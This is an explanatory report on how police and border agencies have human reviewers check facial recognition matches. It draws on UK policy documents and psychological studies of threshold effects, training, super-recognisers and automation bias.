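# Training people to check facial recognition and other forensic matches, and who is accountable for the result

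## How is a facial recognition result turned into a decision about a person?

Facial recognition software estimates how alike two faces are. Police forces use it to identify strangers in camera recordings, border agencies use it to check that travellers match their passport photos, and forensic laboratories use similar software to search for fingerprints. In a police search, the software only produces a possible match, which a person checks and accepts or rejects. An investigator then decides whether to question or arrest the matched person.

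POST, the UK Parliament's office for briefings on science and technology, says facial recognition software works in three steps. It finds a face in an image, converts the face's features into a set of numbers called a template, and compares the template with others. Each comparison produces a similarity score. A one-to-one comparison checks whether two images show the same person. In a one-to-many search, the software compares one image with a whole database, and each face in the database adds a chance of error.

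### One image, from the camera to the investigator

South Wales Police and Gwent Police's *Policy Document for the use of Retrospective Facial Recognition Technology (RFR)* (April 2025 version) describes how the two Welsh forces search for a face after an event, such as a theft recorded by a shop camera. The investigator sends the footage to an identification unit, where an operator checks that the search has a law enforcement purpose, picks the most suitable frame, crops it to the face and, if necessary, adjusts the lighting, orientation or scale. The result is called the probe image. If the software finds no face in it, the operator can change the image or the settings and try again. Human choices therefore shape the search before any comparison takes place.

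The software then compares the probe image with police custody photographs and returns the 50 most similar. The operator works through this candidate list, comparing faces side by side or overlaid, and allows for dim light, a hat or a lowered head. The two forces use "match" to mean that the operator believes the images show the same person. They use "possible match" more loosely, for both the 50 faces that the software lists and the one that the operator thinks worth pursuing.

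Any result goes to the investigating officer, who looks at the images again and compares them with descriptions from the investigation. Before acting, the officer should establish reasonable grounds through further enquiries, including some that might point away from the person.

The operator may also consider "locally held intelligence" when deciding on a match. This can help, but if the operator picks a candidate partly because that person has a record of stealing from nearby shops, the record is not new evidence when an investigator later finds it. Using this intelligence can also lead to contextual bias, the influence of case information that is irrelevant to the comparison.

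British police use the Police National Database for searches across the whole country. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an official test of the database's software reports that it holds about 19 million custody images and handles around 25,000 searches a month. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025) reports that the software can search 16 million of those images, many of them duplicates, and returns at most 50 candidates. Police Scotland ran 3,813 such searches in 2023–24 and obtained 57 leads. The person checking a candidate list therefore usually finds no match, though the Commissioner suspected that poor Scottish custody photographs had caused searches to miss some people they should have found.

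### Scores and thresholds

Facial recognition software reports a possible match when the similarity score between two images is above a set threshold. A score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the images show the same person, and different products score on different scales. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that, for live cameras, London and South Wales use a threshold of 0.64, while Essex, with another supplier's software, has used 55.

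The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the test that the Home Office summarised, measured how different thresholds affect the results of the national database's algorithm. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people whose photographs were in a collection of about 180,000 images, and 3,914 for people whose photographs were not in it.

| Threshold | Person absent: search returned somebody anyway | Person present: search found them |
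|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |

With no threshold, the right person came top in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search for someone who is not in the collection then returns a list made up entirely of wrong people. The searches were also relatively easy, because most of the photographs were sharp and well posed and the collection was roughly one-ninetieth the size of the searchable national one.

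Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides how many false matches reach the reviewer and which racial groups they mostly involve. At a threshold of 0.80, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match in 0.04% of cases for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that police chiefs raised the national threshold after the laboratory found such differences, but lost correct matches along with false ones. They told chief constables of the change in November 2024 and lowered the threshold again later that month after users complained. The Home Office relies heavily on two people, the operator and the investigator, to check the photographs and keep the algorithm's bias from influencing investigations.

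### Why an innocent candidate resembles the offender

Software that wrongly reports a match in one of every million comparisons between different people would work well at a passport gate, where it would let through one impostor in a million. But in a search of 10 million faces, the same software would produce 10 false matches on average. If the offender is in the database and the software finds him, he will be one of about 11 people reported as matches. If he isn't in the database, all of the roughly 10 people reported will be innocent.

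The calculation assumes that one in a million is the right average for this probe image, that each entry is a different person, and that the list is long enough to show everyone above the threshold. Real databases contain duplicates, and false matches cluster. In the laboratory's test, most candidates shared the ethnicity and gender of the person in the probe image, and a pair of identical twins scored as high against each other as two pictures of one person normally do. The one-in-a-million rate is invented but plausible. The laboratory's 13.1% at a threshold of 0.75, spread over about 180,000 comparisons, is roughly one false match in 1.3 million.

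Those ten innocent people are on the list because the software ranked millions of faces by their likeness to the probe image and kept the top results. An officer who is struck by the likeness has therefore learned little that the search had not already used. Some candidates are easy to reject. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner describes how a probe image of an older, bald white man may bring up a young Black woman with a full head of hair. The candidates left after a reviewer has rejected such obvious mismatches are harder to judge.

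Background checks can mislead in the same way. *Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications* (White, Towler and colleagues, 2021), evidence that a group of psychologists and legal scholars gave to Parliament, warns of databases full of plausible suspects, such as people who have previous convictions or live near the crime. In a custody database, many of the other 49 candidates may also have a criminal record, so the record of the man on the screen is less damning than it sounds.

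### Live cameras, phones and passport gates

Live facial recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. Alerts go to nearby officers, who have to decide within moments whether to approach. According to the Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), the chance of a false alert with a watchlist of 10,000 images is at worst 1 in 6,000. POST reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true. The ten false alerts make up about 0.5% of alerts but only 0.0003% of faces scanned, and the choice between these two measures has caused confusion. White and colleagues recall that, for an earlier trial of a live system in London, the police published a false-positive rate of 0.1% and University of Essex researchers published one of 80%. The police had divided the number of false alerts by everyone who walked past,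 while the researchers had divided it by the people the software flagged. The researchers' measure is the relevant one for someone an officer has just stopped.

In operator-initiated recognition, an officer photographs a person who cannot or will not give a name and searches for the face with a phone app. This is still a one-to-many search, but the person is present and can answer questions.

A passport gate makes a one-to-one comparison between the traveller and the passport photograph, so database size doesn't affect the result. If the similarity score is too low, the gate stays shut and a border officer takes over. The gate admits an impostor if it makes a false match, and delays an honest traveller if it misses a match.

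### Who decides what

The operator in the Welsh workflow is a facial reviewer, who checks the list of candidates fairly quickly, often with limited training, and decides whether to pass any of them on. A facial examiner has long training, compares two images in detail and may give an expert opinion in court on whether they show the same person. The *Discipline Overview* from the IAI, a professional body for forensic identification, says skilled practitioners should spend at least half their working time on facial identification, yet the IAI offers no certificate in it. Despite the differences between reviewers and examiners, a draft table of recommended training from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends the same training for both in every subject except presenting evidence in court.

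A super-recogniser is a person with an unusually high natural ability to recognise faces. The term doesn't refer to a job, and a super-recogniser may or may not work as a reviewer. OSAC's *Evaluation into the validity of facial comparison training methods* (2023), a call for research from a US forensic standards body, notes that innate ability varies significantly between people even when the images are good.

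The investigator decides what happens to the person. South Wales Police and Gwent Police make the investigator responsible for checking the quality of the match, for corroborating it and for any action that follows, although the investigator may know much less about comparing faces than the operator who supplied the match.

The rule for this last step, in the Home Office's wording, is that search results "are not evidential and are treated as intelligence". Investigators can use them to decide where to look, but not to prove who committed the crime. Proof has to come from corroborating evidence that does not derive from the software's match, such as a fingerprint on the till or the stolen goods in the suspect's flat. A colleague's agreement that the faces look alike is not corroboration, since the software chose the face for its likeness. The rule covers only the search result, so an examiner's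 separate comparison of the two images can still go before a court.

In 2026 HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, found in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a possible match. In a Home Office survey of 779 database users, described by Biometric Update, about a third were wrong or unsure about whether a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification, which it does not. Only 13% of eligible users took part, so the true share could be higher or lower. Even a lead that never reaches court can do harm. White and colleagues point out that an early mistake can influence how investigators interpret later evidence and can lead to a wrongful arrest.

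### Two kinds of error

A reviewer can match images of two different people (a false match) or fail to match two images of the same person (a missed match). A single accuracy figure does not show how many of each error a reviewer made. In the invented counts below, three reviewers each judge 100 pairs of images that show the same person and 100 pairs that show different people.

| Reviewer | Same person: "match" | Same person: "no match" (missed match) | Different people: "match" (false match) | Different people: "no match" | d′ | c |
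|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 30 | 70 | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| B | 70 | 30 | 10 | 90 | 1.81 | +0.38 |
| C | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 2.56 | 0 |

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well a person tells matches from non-matches. Criterion (c) measures how readily they say "match", and is negative if they tend to say it readily and positive if they are reluctant. If H is the proportion of same-person pairs that the person calls a match, and F is the proportion of different-person pairs that they call a match, then d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve (0.5 becomes 0, and 0.9 becomes about 1.28).

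A and B both get 160 of the 200 pairs right and are equally good at comparing faces, but B is more reluctant to call a match. A course that turned A into B would cut false matches by two thirds and triple missed matches, without making anyone better at comparing faces. Only C is better at the task. Software also has a criterion, its threshold, and every row of the laboratory's table describes the same algorithm at a different threshold.

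Which reviewer a police force should prefer depends on how many of the pairs are true matches. If only ten of 1,000 pairs show the same person, reviewer A would on average confirm nine of the ten and wrongly confirm 297 other pairs. Reviewer B would on average confirm seven and wrongly confirm 99.

### Automation bias

Automation bias means following an automated output when the evidence one has, properly weighed, does not support it. A reviewer can be right to agree with the software, because its record of accuracy is part of the evidence. If the software is right in 99 out of 100 comparisons and a reviewer working alone is right in 80, she would make one mistake by always agreeing with it and 20 by working alone. A high rate of agreement therefore does not show whether a reviewer is biased. To find out, researchers have to look at cases where the software is wrong, or compare how people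 judge the same faces with and without its answer.

A good record also holds only for conditions like those that produced it. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the top candidate was almost always right when the person was in the collection and always wrong when the person was not. A reviewer handling a real search does not know whether the person is in the collection. Police Scotland got a lead from fewer than 2% of its searches of the national database. Unless its staff overlooked a great many true matches, accepting the top candidate every time would nearly always have pointed to the wrong person.

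White and colleagues warn that match scores can also bias the operators who see them and may lead to confident misidentifications. Suppose an operator sees that a candidate's ear is plainly the wrong shape and has no reason to blame the camera angle, but passes him on because the score is high. That is automation bias under the definition above, even if the man later turns out to be the thief.

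## How well can people compare unfamiliar faces, and does training improve them?

Most people are much worse at recognising strangers than friends and relatives, whom they recognise even in bad light or after a haircut. Many assume they are good with faces in general because they can recognise people they know. Someone who knows a face has seen it change and can ignore the changes that don't matter. Without that experience, a person comparing two photographs of a stranger has to guess whether a fuller cheek means the man is ten years older or is someone else.

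People often make mistakes when comparing unfamiliar faces, even with both pictures in front of them. *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (Towler, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) reports a typical error rate of 20–30% in such tests, for both novices and trained staff. In a trial it cites, passport officers compared people standing in front of them with photo documents, and accepted 14% of the fraudulent documents and rejected 6% of the valid ones. White and colleagues told Parliament that most people think the task is easier than it is.

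When researchers test how well people compare unfamiliar faces, they often withhold the facial recognition software's score or verdict, because seeing it can sway people's answers. The results indicate how many of the software's errors a reviewer could catch by looking at the faces alone.

### Choosing from a candidate list

The Australian Passport Office searches its photographs to find out whether an applicant already holds a passport under another name. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) based a test on this task in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. They used commercial software to compare real application photographs with more than a million passport images, and for each applicant kept the eight strangers it ranked most similar. In half of the lists, they replaced the lowest-ranked stranger with an earlier photograph of the applicant. Participants saw the applicant's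 photograph above the eight candidates and had to pick out the match or say there was none.

In the first experiment, 36 students each judged 300 lists with no time limit. They were right on 45% of lists for adults, 41% for adolescents and young adults, and 39% for children. The earlier photographs of the adults were almost ten years old on average, which made true matches hard to spot. But the students also did badly on lists that contained no match, where ageing could not explain the errors. The researchers attributed the poor results to the search software, which finds closer lookalikes among a million faces than an experimenter can find in a small collection.

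A second experiment compared untrained people with two groups of passport staff. Everyone judged 180 lists and had 18 seconds for each.

| Group | People tested | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Facial reviewers | 24 | 48.1% |
| Facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The reviewers did no better than the untrained group, although they had worked at the passport office for eight years on average and staff in their role check about 60 candidate lists a day. Their score is even less impressive than it looks, because answering "no match" every time would have scored 50% without accusing any innocent applicants or catching any fraudsters.

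The examiners' lead of about 20 percentage points came from choosing the wrong person less often. When the list held no match, they picked somebody about 25 points less often than the others. When it held a match, they picked the wrong face about 20 points less often but were just as likely to say that nobody matched. In a police search, examiners with this pattern would wrongly identify fewer innocent people but would still overlook some offenders. The size of the lead is uncertain because there were only seven examiners and their scores varied widely.

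In earlier research, people made more mistakes with faces from other ethnic groups, but the participants in this study as a whole did slightly better when the applicant was not white (52% of lists correct, against 48%). White and colleagues suggest that the database may be the reason. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so there are more potential lookalikes for a white applicant. If they are right, which groups' lists are hardest to review will depend on who is in the database as well as who is reviewing the lists.

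The software in the experiment is now more than a decade old, but better software does not necessarily make the reviewer's job easier. Clothier and colleagues (2024) compared candidate lists from older algorithms and newer ones based on deep learning. According to the summary in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), examiners did worse on the newer lists because the wrong candidates were more convincing. They picked the right person less often when he was on the list and rejected the whole list less often when he was not. The search as a whole may still improve, since a more accurate algorithm puts the right person on the list more often. But a police force that upgrades its software cannot assume that its staff will catch the same share of errors as before.

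The same paper also describes an experiment by Heyer and colleagues in which Australian government face examiners reviewed lists of 10, 50 and 100 images. With longer lists, they picked more wrong people and found fewer of the right ones. Showing a Welsh operator 50 candidates rather than fewer makes it more likely that the offender is among them, but it also leaves the operator with more lookalikes to reject.

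### What a stricter threshold leaves for the reviewer

The false matches that pass a strict threshold are the closest lookalikes, so they should be the hardest for people to detect. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder they are in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*. The four commercial algorithms they used score on different scales, so the researchers set each algorithm's thresholds by how often it matched different people in a common set of photographs. The thresholds ranged from the most lenient, with one false match in 1,000 comparisons, to the strictest, with one in a million.

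The four thresholds defined three bands of similarity. From each band, the researchers took the three pairs of different people that each algorithm scored highest. For each algorithm, they added the three lowest-scoring pairs of the same person above the strictest threshold. This produced 39 separate pairs, which they call the Difficult Facial Image Comparison Test. Each of 801 untrained volunteers judged 12 pairs chosen with one algorithm, on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. The researchers counted "not sure" as "different".

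| Band of false match rates | False matches that volunteers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

The middle percentage follows from the published d′ and c. The volunteers recognised only 67% of the true matches.

In the paper's own figures, the share of false matches that volunteers detected fell from about 91% to 79% at the strictest setting, so the share they missed more than doubled. The paper overstates the change at one point, saying that detection rates "dropped by more than half".

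All three rows use the same true matches, so if volunteers accept more false matches in one band, both d′ and c fall for that band, even if nobody has changed how readily they say "match". The pairs also came in random order. The fall in c therefore may not mean that volunteers became readier to say "match" when the pairs were difficult.

A strict threshold still leaves fewer errors overall. Suppose software makes a million comparisons between different people. If one in 1,000 passes the threshold, reviewers receive 1,000 false matches and, at an acceptance rate of 8.5%, accept about 85. If one in 100,000 passes, they receive ten and, at 21%, accept about two. But reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors at the strict setting, so a force that has tightened its threshold should rely less on their check of each remaining match.

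Volunteers also found some algorithms' errors harder to catch than others'. In the strictest band, they accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms and about 29% from another (calculated from the published d′ and c). Edakoth and colleagues recommend that buyers consider how well people can catch an algorithm's errors as well as how many it makes. The advice is sensible, but the comparison rests on three pairs per algorithm in each band, so a single pair of unusually close lookalikes could account for much of the gap, even if more volunteers were tested on the same pairs.

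Police work would probably produce more errors than this test. The photographs were sharp, evenly lit and taken from the front, and they came from only about 2,000 people, so there were fewer close lookalikes than in a national database. The volunteers judged single pairs rather than working through a list. They also saw three non-matches for every match, which may have encouraged them to answer "different". With an even mix, they might have been worse at rejecting false matches and better at recognising true ones. The volunteers had no training, though, and the researchers expect trained examiners to catch more of the errors.

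### Why people miss rare mismatches

Almost everyone who shows a passport at a border is its rightful owner, so officers there face what psychologists call the low-prevalence effect, in which people overlook things that seldom appear. The same problem occurs when people search luggage for weapons or scans for tumours.

People might miss a rare impostor because they stop looking too soon. Or they might notice that the face looks different but want stronger evidence before calling it a mismatch, which is a shift in criterion. Extra time should help an officer who looks too briefly, but not one who has noticed a different jawline and attributed it to weight loss.

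Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020), in *You shall not pass*, tested how the frequency of mismatches affects students comparing a face with the photograph on an identity card. In the first experiment, the photographs were taken on the same day, and mismatches made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the pairs. When mismatches were rare, the students said "match" more readily, but their ability to tell matches from mismatches (d′) did not change. In two further experiments, the rare type of pair made up 10% of the pairs, and the photographs were taken at least six months apart in one and at least a year apart in the other. In these experiments, d′ fell as well. Viewers have more reason to excuse a difference when genuine cardholders no longer look much like their photographs.

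Telling the students whether they were right did not solve the problem. In the second experiment, the frequency of mismatches affected accuracy only among students who received feedback. Feedback made them more accurate on the common type of pair but less accurate on the rare type, probably because they learned from it which answer was usually correct. In the third experiment, where an ordinary selfie replaced one of the studio photographs, the criterion for judging two faces a match shifted even without feedback.

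Officers at a real border get less balanced feedback than participants in a laboratory. They may soon find out if they reject a genuine traveller, because the traveller can produce another document, but they will probably never see an impostor again after admitting them. Over the years, this could teach officers to be less suspicious.

Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, tested whether professionals also tend to miss mismatches when they are rare. They recruited door staff and bartenders, who should meet more fake ID cards than most people, and a second group that included border officers, police officers and security guards. Their second experiment had 704 participants and their third had 1,462, and both replaced one photograph with a video of a person turning their head. The professionals missed rare mismatches in the same way as everyone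 else, and neither their occupation nor the experience and training they reported made a reliable difference. Most of this evidence comes from people who described their own jobs to an online survey company, so it is weak evidence about any particular force or its training, but it does make it unlikely that ordinary work experience prevents these errors.

Weatherford and colleagues also reviewed earlier work and found that extra time, warnings about errors and short bursts of mismatched pairs had not eliminated the effect, which suggests a shift in criterion. The effect has not appeared in every study. Bindemann, Avetisyan and Blackwell had people judge 49 pairs containing either no mismatches or 24, followed by a final mismatched pair. In several versions of the experiment, people who had seen 24 mismatches were more likely to miss the last one. The 2020 paper offers an explanation. The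 people in the final pair looked much more alike than those in the earlier mismatches, so the group that had seen obvious mismatches was unprepared for a subtle one. The experimenters also gave no feedback after each pair.

Police searches can have the opposite effect. When matches were rare in the experiments, participants became reluctant to say "match" and missed more of them. An operator whose search results seldom include the right person should therefore tend to miss offenders, if nothing else influences her. An officer responding to live camera alerts is in a similar position to the passport officer. More than 99% of the Metropolitan Police's alerts in 2024–25 were true, so an officer might go months without seeing a false one and become less likely to recognise it. The experiments did not test police searches or live alerts, but they suggest that the same person could need different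 practice for each job.

### What professional courses achieve

Many organisations treat attending a course as proof that a person can compare faces, and courts accept training as evidence of expertise. Before 2019, the only published evaluation of a professional course dated from the 1970s. Woodhead, Baddeley and Simmonds tested police officers before and after three days of training in noticing and labelling distinctive features, and found that the officers did no better than an untrained group.

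Towler and colleagues examined the materials of eleven courses, nine from police, passport, border and security agencies in Australia, Finland, Britain and the United States, and two from a private biometrics company. Every course taught facial anatomy and feature-by-feature comparison. Many also taught trainees to sort features into types, such as round or square faces, a method that had not improved accuracy when the same researchers tested it. Fewer than half taught that comparing strangers' faces is difficult, only two mentioned studies of error rates, and only one cited research to support its methods.

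The researchers then tested four of the courses, comparing accuracy before and after training with that of people who took other instruction.

| Course | Trainees | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two online courses, one hour each | 60 students | No improvement on three tests |
| Half a day, in person | 204 government staff | No improvement on three tests |
| Three days, in person | 32 UK police officers and civilian staff | Improvement on two tests, none on the test resembling casework |

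The results support the conclusion that the short courses had no effect, rather than merely failing to show a benefit. They were between 33 and 111 times more likely if the training had no effect than if it had one for the online courses, and between 5 and 14 times more likely for the half-day course. The staff on the half-day course had done facial comparison for seven years on average, and about half had taken an earlier course, but the researchers also found no benefit among those without previous training.

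After the half-day course, 93% of trainees believed they had become better at identifying faces, as did 31% of the comparison group, who had taken a course on resolving conflicts. Trainees' opinions are therefore a poor way to evaluate a course. An ineffective course may even do harm if its graduates trust their own judgement more, or if colleagues trust them more.

The three-day course introduced trainees to the slow, feature-by-feature comparison that forensic examiners use. They improved to 93% on a short version of the Glasgow Face Matching Test, which uses clear photographs taken on the same day. They also improved on a test with clear photographs shown upright and upside down. But when they compared custody-style photographs with poorer images, such as stills from security cameras, they scored 72% after the course, against 71% for the comparison group of students. The researchers suggest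 that the poor images may not have contained enough detail for the method to work. If so, the course would help staff who compare passport photographs more than it would help the police officers it was designed for.

Even the improvement on the Glasgow test calls for some caution. Each version of the test had only 17 or 18 pairs, so one more correct answer raised a trainee's score by nearly six percentage points. The trainees took the final tests the day after the course ended, so the results don't show how long any benefit lasts.

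The three-day course also failed to teach trainees which facial features help to show whether two pictures are of the same person. In one test, trainees rated the similarity of 11 features, such as the ears, eyes and nose, and the researchers checked how well the ratings predicted whether the faces belonged to the same person. In earlier research, examiners' ratings had predicted this better than novices' ratings, but the course did not make the trainees' ratings more predictive.

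Feature comparison can still be worth teaching. Edakoth and colleagues cite research in which inexperienced reviewers became more accurate after being told to concentrate on particular features, and Towler and colleagues cite their own earlier experiment, in which feature-by-feature comparison helped novices. Learning the names of the parts of an ear or deciding that a face is oval is not enough to determine whether two photographs show the same man, so a useful course would have to direct trainees' attention to the right features in the kinds of image they actually see.

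### Feedback, mentoring and years in the job

Several studies have found that people get better at matching faces when they are told after each attempt whether they were right. This is consistent with the low-prevalence experiments, because feedback can teach people which answer is usually correct as well as which differences matter. Learning to expect the usual answer does harm when the rare cases are the important ones. Training with equal numbers of matches and non-matches avoids much of that risk, though its benefits may fade once trainees return to a job where one answer is nearly always right.

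All eleven courses that Towler and colleagues reviewed included exercises with feedback, yet none of the short courses they tested improved accuracy. A few exercises in a morning may be too little. Examiners, by contrast, can spend years working alongside senior colleagues, who comment on their conclusions and on how they analysed each feature. An experiment by Dowsett and Burton gives this arrangement some support, because people who were poor at comparing faces did better in tests after working with someone who was good at it.

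Experience alone does not seem to make people better at comparing faces. In the passport study by White and colleagues, length of service was unrelated to accuracy among both reviewers and examiners. Towler and colleagues cite several other studies that found the same for reviewers. This is not surprising, because a reviewer may make thousands of decisions without learning which were wrong. The evidence for examiners is much thinner, because it comes from seven people who had all been at the passport office for between two and eight years.

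Nobody can yet say how much of the examiners' advantage comes from mentoring. Talented or highly motivated people may be more likely to apply for the job and to stay in it. The passport office had no formal test for choosing examiners at the time of the study, but people who believed they were good at the work could still have chosen to apply. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test examiners when they are hired and follow them through their training, preferably alongside equally talented people who do not receive it.

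### Selecting people who are already good at it

Some people are so much better than others at comparing faces that choosing the right staff can matter more than training them. The passport staff's individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. White and colleagues told Parliament that some training methods help, but that the gains are small compared with those from selecting staff.

*Selecting police super-recognisers* (Dunn, Towler and colleagues, 2023) describes a selection process in Australia's New South Wales Police Force. About 1,600 employees took three online tests of face memory and matching. On average, they performed like ordinary participants on two tests and somewhat better on the third. Under the stricter of two selection rules, 15 people passed by scoring at least 1.7 standard deviations above the normal average on every test. The weaker rule required only that the average of the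 three scores be that high, and 54 people passed, including those 15.

A high score on a single day can partly reflect luck, so the researchers invited these people to take ten more tests weeks later. Of the 38 who came, 11 had met the strict rule. On a candidate-list test like the one for passport staff, the 38 averaged 65% and the 11 averaged 73%. Both groups beat the students and did about as well as examiners did in earlier research, although that group of examiners was very small. Across the laboratory tests of face memory and matching, the 38 were about 20% better than the comparison group.

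No course in the earlier evaluation produced a gain close to that, but selection also has limits. Fewer than 1% of the employees passed the strict rule, which is enough to staff a small specialist unit but not to fill every post that might receive an alert. Even the strict group was wrong on more than a quarter of the candidate lists. The super-recognisers were also no better than students at remembering the scene in which they had first seen a face, which would matter if one of them claimed to have noticed a suspect at a particular place.

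### How examiners and super-recognisers differ

Examiners and super-recognisers reach similar accuracy in different ways. Dunn and colleagues gave super-recognisers a test that examiners had taken in earlier research. People taking the test compare pairs of photographs for either 2 or 30 seconds. Accuracy was measured as the chance that a person gives a higher similarity rating to a randomly chosen matching pair than to a randomly chosen non-matching one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. With 2 seconds, the super-recognisers scored 0.88 and did clearly better than the examiners. With 30 seconds, they scored 0.94 and the examiners caught up.

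The examiners' reliance on time suggests that they have learned a method and are not simply super-recognisers. The results with upside-down faces also suggest this. Inversion usually makes faces much harder to compare because it disrupts the impression of the face as a whole, but people can still compare separate features. At 2 seconds, inversion impaired the examiners less than it did the super-recognisers. At 30 seconds, it impaired both groups about equally, and less than it did students, so super-recognisers may also switch to comparing features when they have time. An agency that asks examiners for instant decisions therefore loses much of the advantage their training may have given them.

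In *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) analysed how sure 57 examiners and 13 super-recognisers without forensic training were of their answers after they had compared the same 20 pairs of photographs. Participants had up to three months and could use any tools they liked. On the measure that runs from 0.5 to 1, the median examiner scored 0.93 and the median super-recogniser 0.83. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 13 super-recognisers the study could easily have missed a real one.

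Participants answered on a scale from −3, strong support for different people, to +3, strong support for the same person. Examiners most often chose −2 or +2, while super-recognisers most often chose −3 or +3 and tended to avoid the middle of the scale. Super-recognisers were also more cautious about declaring two faces different than about declaring them the same, whereas examiners used both halves of the scale alike.

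If two groups make the same number of mistakes, the one that uses the ends of the scale more often will probably make more of them with high confidence. In a police investigation, a super-recogniser's wrong "same person" could become a stronger lead than an examiner's equally wrong but more guarded answer. The examiners' restraint may come partly from professional habit, since the researchers based the scale on those used in forensic work. The habit is still useful, because a guarded answer gives the investigator a reason to keep looking for other evidence.

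In both groups, people who were more confident overall also tended to be more accurate, but this does not show whether a particular confident answer is right. Hahn and colleagues also measured how often members of each group agreed with one another, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement averaged 0.48 between pairs of examiners and 0.26 between pairs of super-recognisers. A police force that shows a difficult pair of photographs to one super-recogniser may therefore get a confident answer that another would not give.

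## Do reviewers correct the algorithm's errors or follow it?

The tests in the previous section measured how well people compare faces on their own. At a passport gate or a police computer, the reviewer usually sees the software's answer before deciding. Psychologists have imitated this by showing participants an answer from real or invented software before asking for their own. Participants followed many of the wrong answers and overruled many of the right ones.

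### Following wrong answers

An officer who supervises passport gates watches the software's results on a screen and should step in when it admits an impostor or rejects a genuine traveller. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, imitated this job with students at the University of Kent. Each student judged 210 pairs of photographs, only 15 of which showed two different people. Every pair carried a coloured label: green for "same", red for "different", or yellow for "unresolved", which represented cases the software could not settle. The researchers set the labels themselves, without using any software, and made 60% right, 20% wrong and 20% unresolved.

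The researchers ran three experiments with 30 students in each. In the first, they told students to ignore the labels. In the second, they told students that most labels were right but some were wrong, and asked them to check each pair carefully.

| Instruction | Pair shows | Correct with right label | Correct with "unresolved" | Correct with wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
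| Ignore the labels | Different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check the labels | Same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check the labels | Different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The labels swayed even the students who were trying to ignore them. Among those who were checking, a wrong "same" label raised the share of false matches they accepted from 31% to 52%. At a gate, accepting a false match would mean letting an impostor through. The same students also rejected 15% of the correct "same" labels and 30% of the correct "different" ones, so they were not simply copying the labels.

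In the third experiment, the researchers tried to build students' trust in the labels by telling them after each answer in the first third of the test whether they were right, and by showing no wrong labels until the last third. Students then did 25 percentage points worse on true matches with a wrong label than with a right one, and 39 points worse on pairs of different people. The 39-point figure rests on little evidence, because each student saw only one wrongly labelled pair of different people in the last third. Across both kinds of pair, these students did significantly worse on wrong labels than students told to ignore the labels, but not significantly worse than students told to check them.

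### What a label changes

Fysh and Bindemann suggested that students in the third experiment might have attended to the labels instead of the faces. If labels distract people, sensitivity (d′) should fall. Alternatively, labels might shift only the criterion, so that people need less resemblance to answer "same" when a pair is labelled "same".

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tried to distinguish these explanations. They recruited 376 volunteers in Maryland and analysed the answers of 343, excluding those who had misjudged pairs of celebrity photographs. Each volunteer rated 12 difficult pairs on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. Some saw no labels, while others saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair and were told that the answer came from a computer, or from a human. The labels were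 right half the time.

| Label | False matches accepted | True matches recognised | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The volunteers' criterion, meaning how alike two faces had to look before they called them a match, clearly changed with the label. Their ability to tell the faces apart, measured by d′, stayed about the same, with differences within the margin of error. Telling people to concentrate harder on the faces would therefore not have solved the problem in this experiment.

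Howard and colleagues describe the effect as a full step on the seven-point scale, for instance from "not sure" to "somewhat certain". The criterion moved that far near the middle of the scale, but the average rating moved by only 0.39 of a step, and the label made a statistically reliable difference for six of the 12 pairs. Such a label is most likely to change the decision of a reviewer who is already undecided.

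Labels had almost the same effect whether they came from a computer or a person, although 18% of volunteers said they did not trust other people to identify someone and only 8% said this of computers. At the end of a police search, an investigator who hears from an operator that the faces match may therefore be as easily swayed by the operator's opinion as the operator was by the software's result. Fysh and Bindemann also cite an experiment by Menon, White and Kemp in which people made more mistakes after being led to believe that two different faces belonged to the same person.

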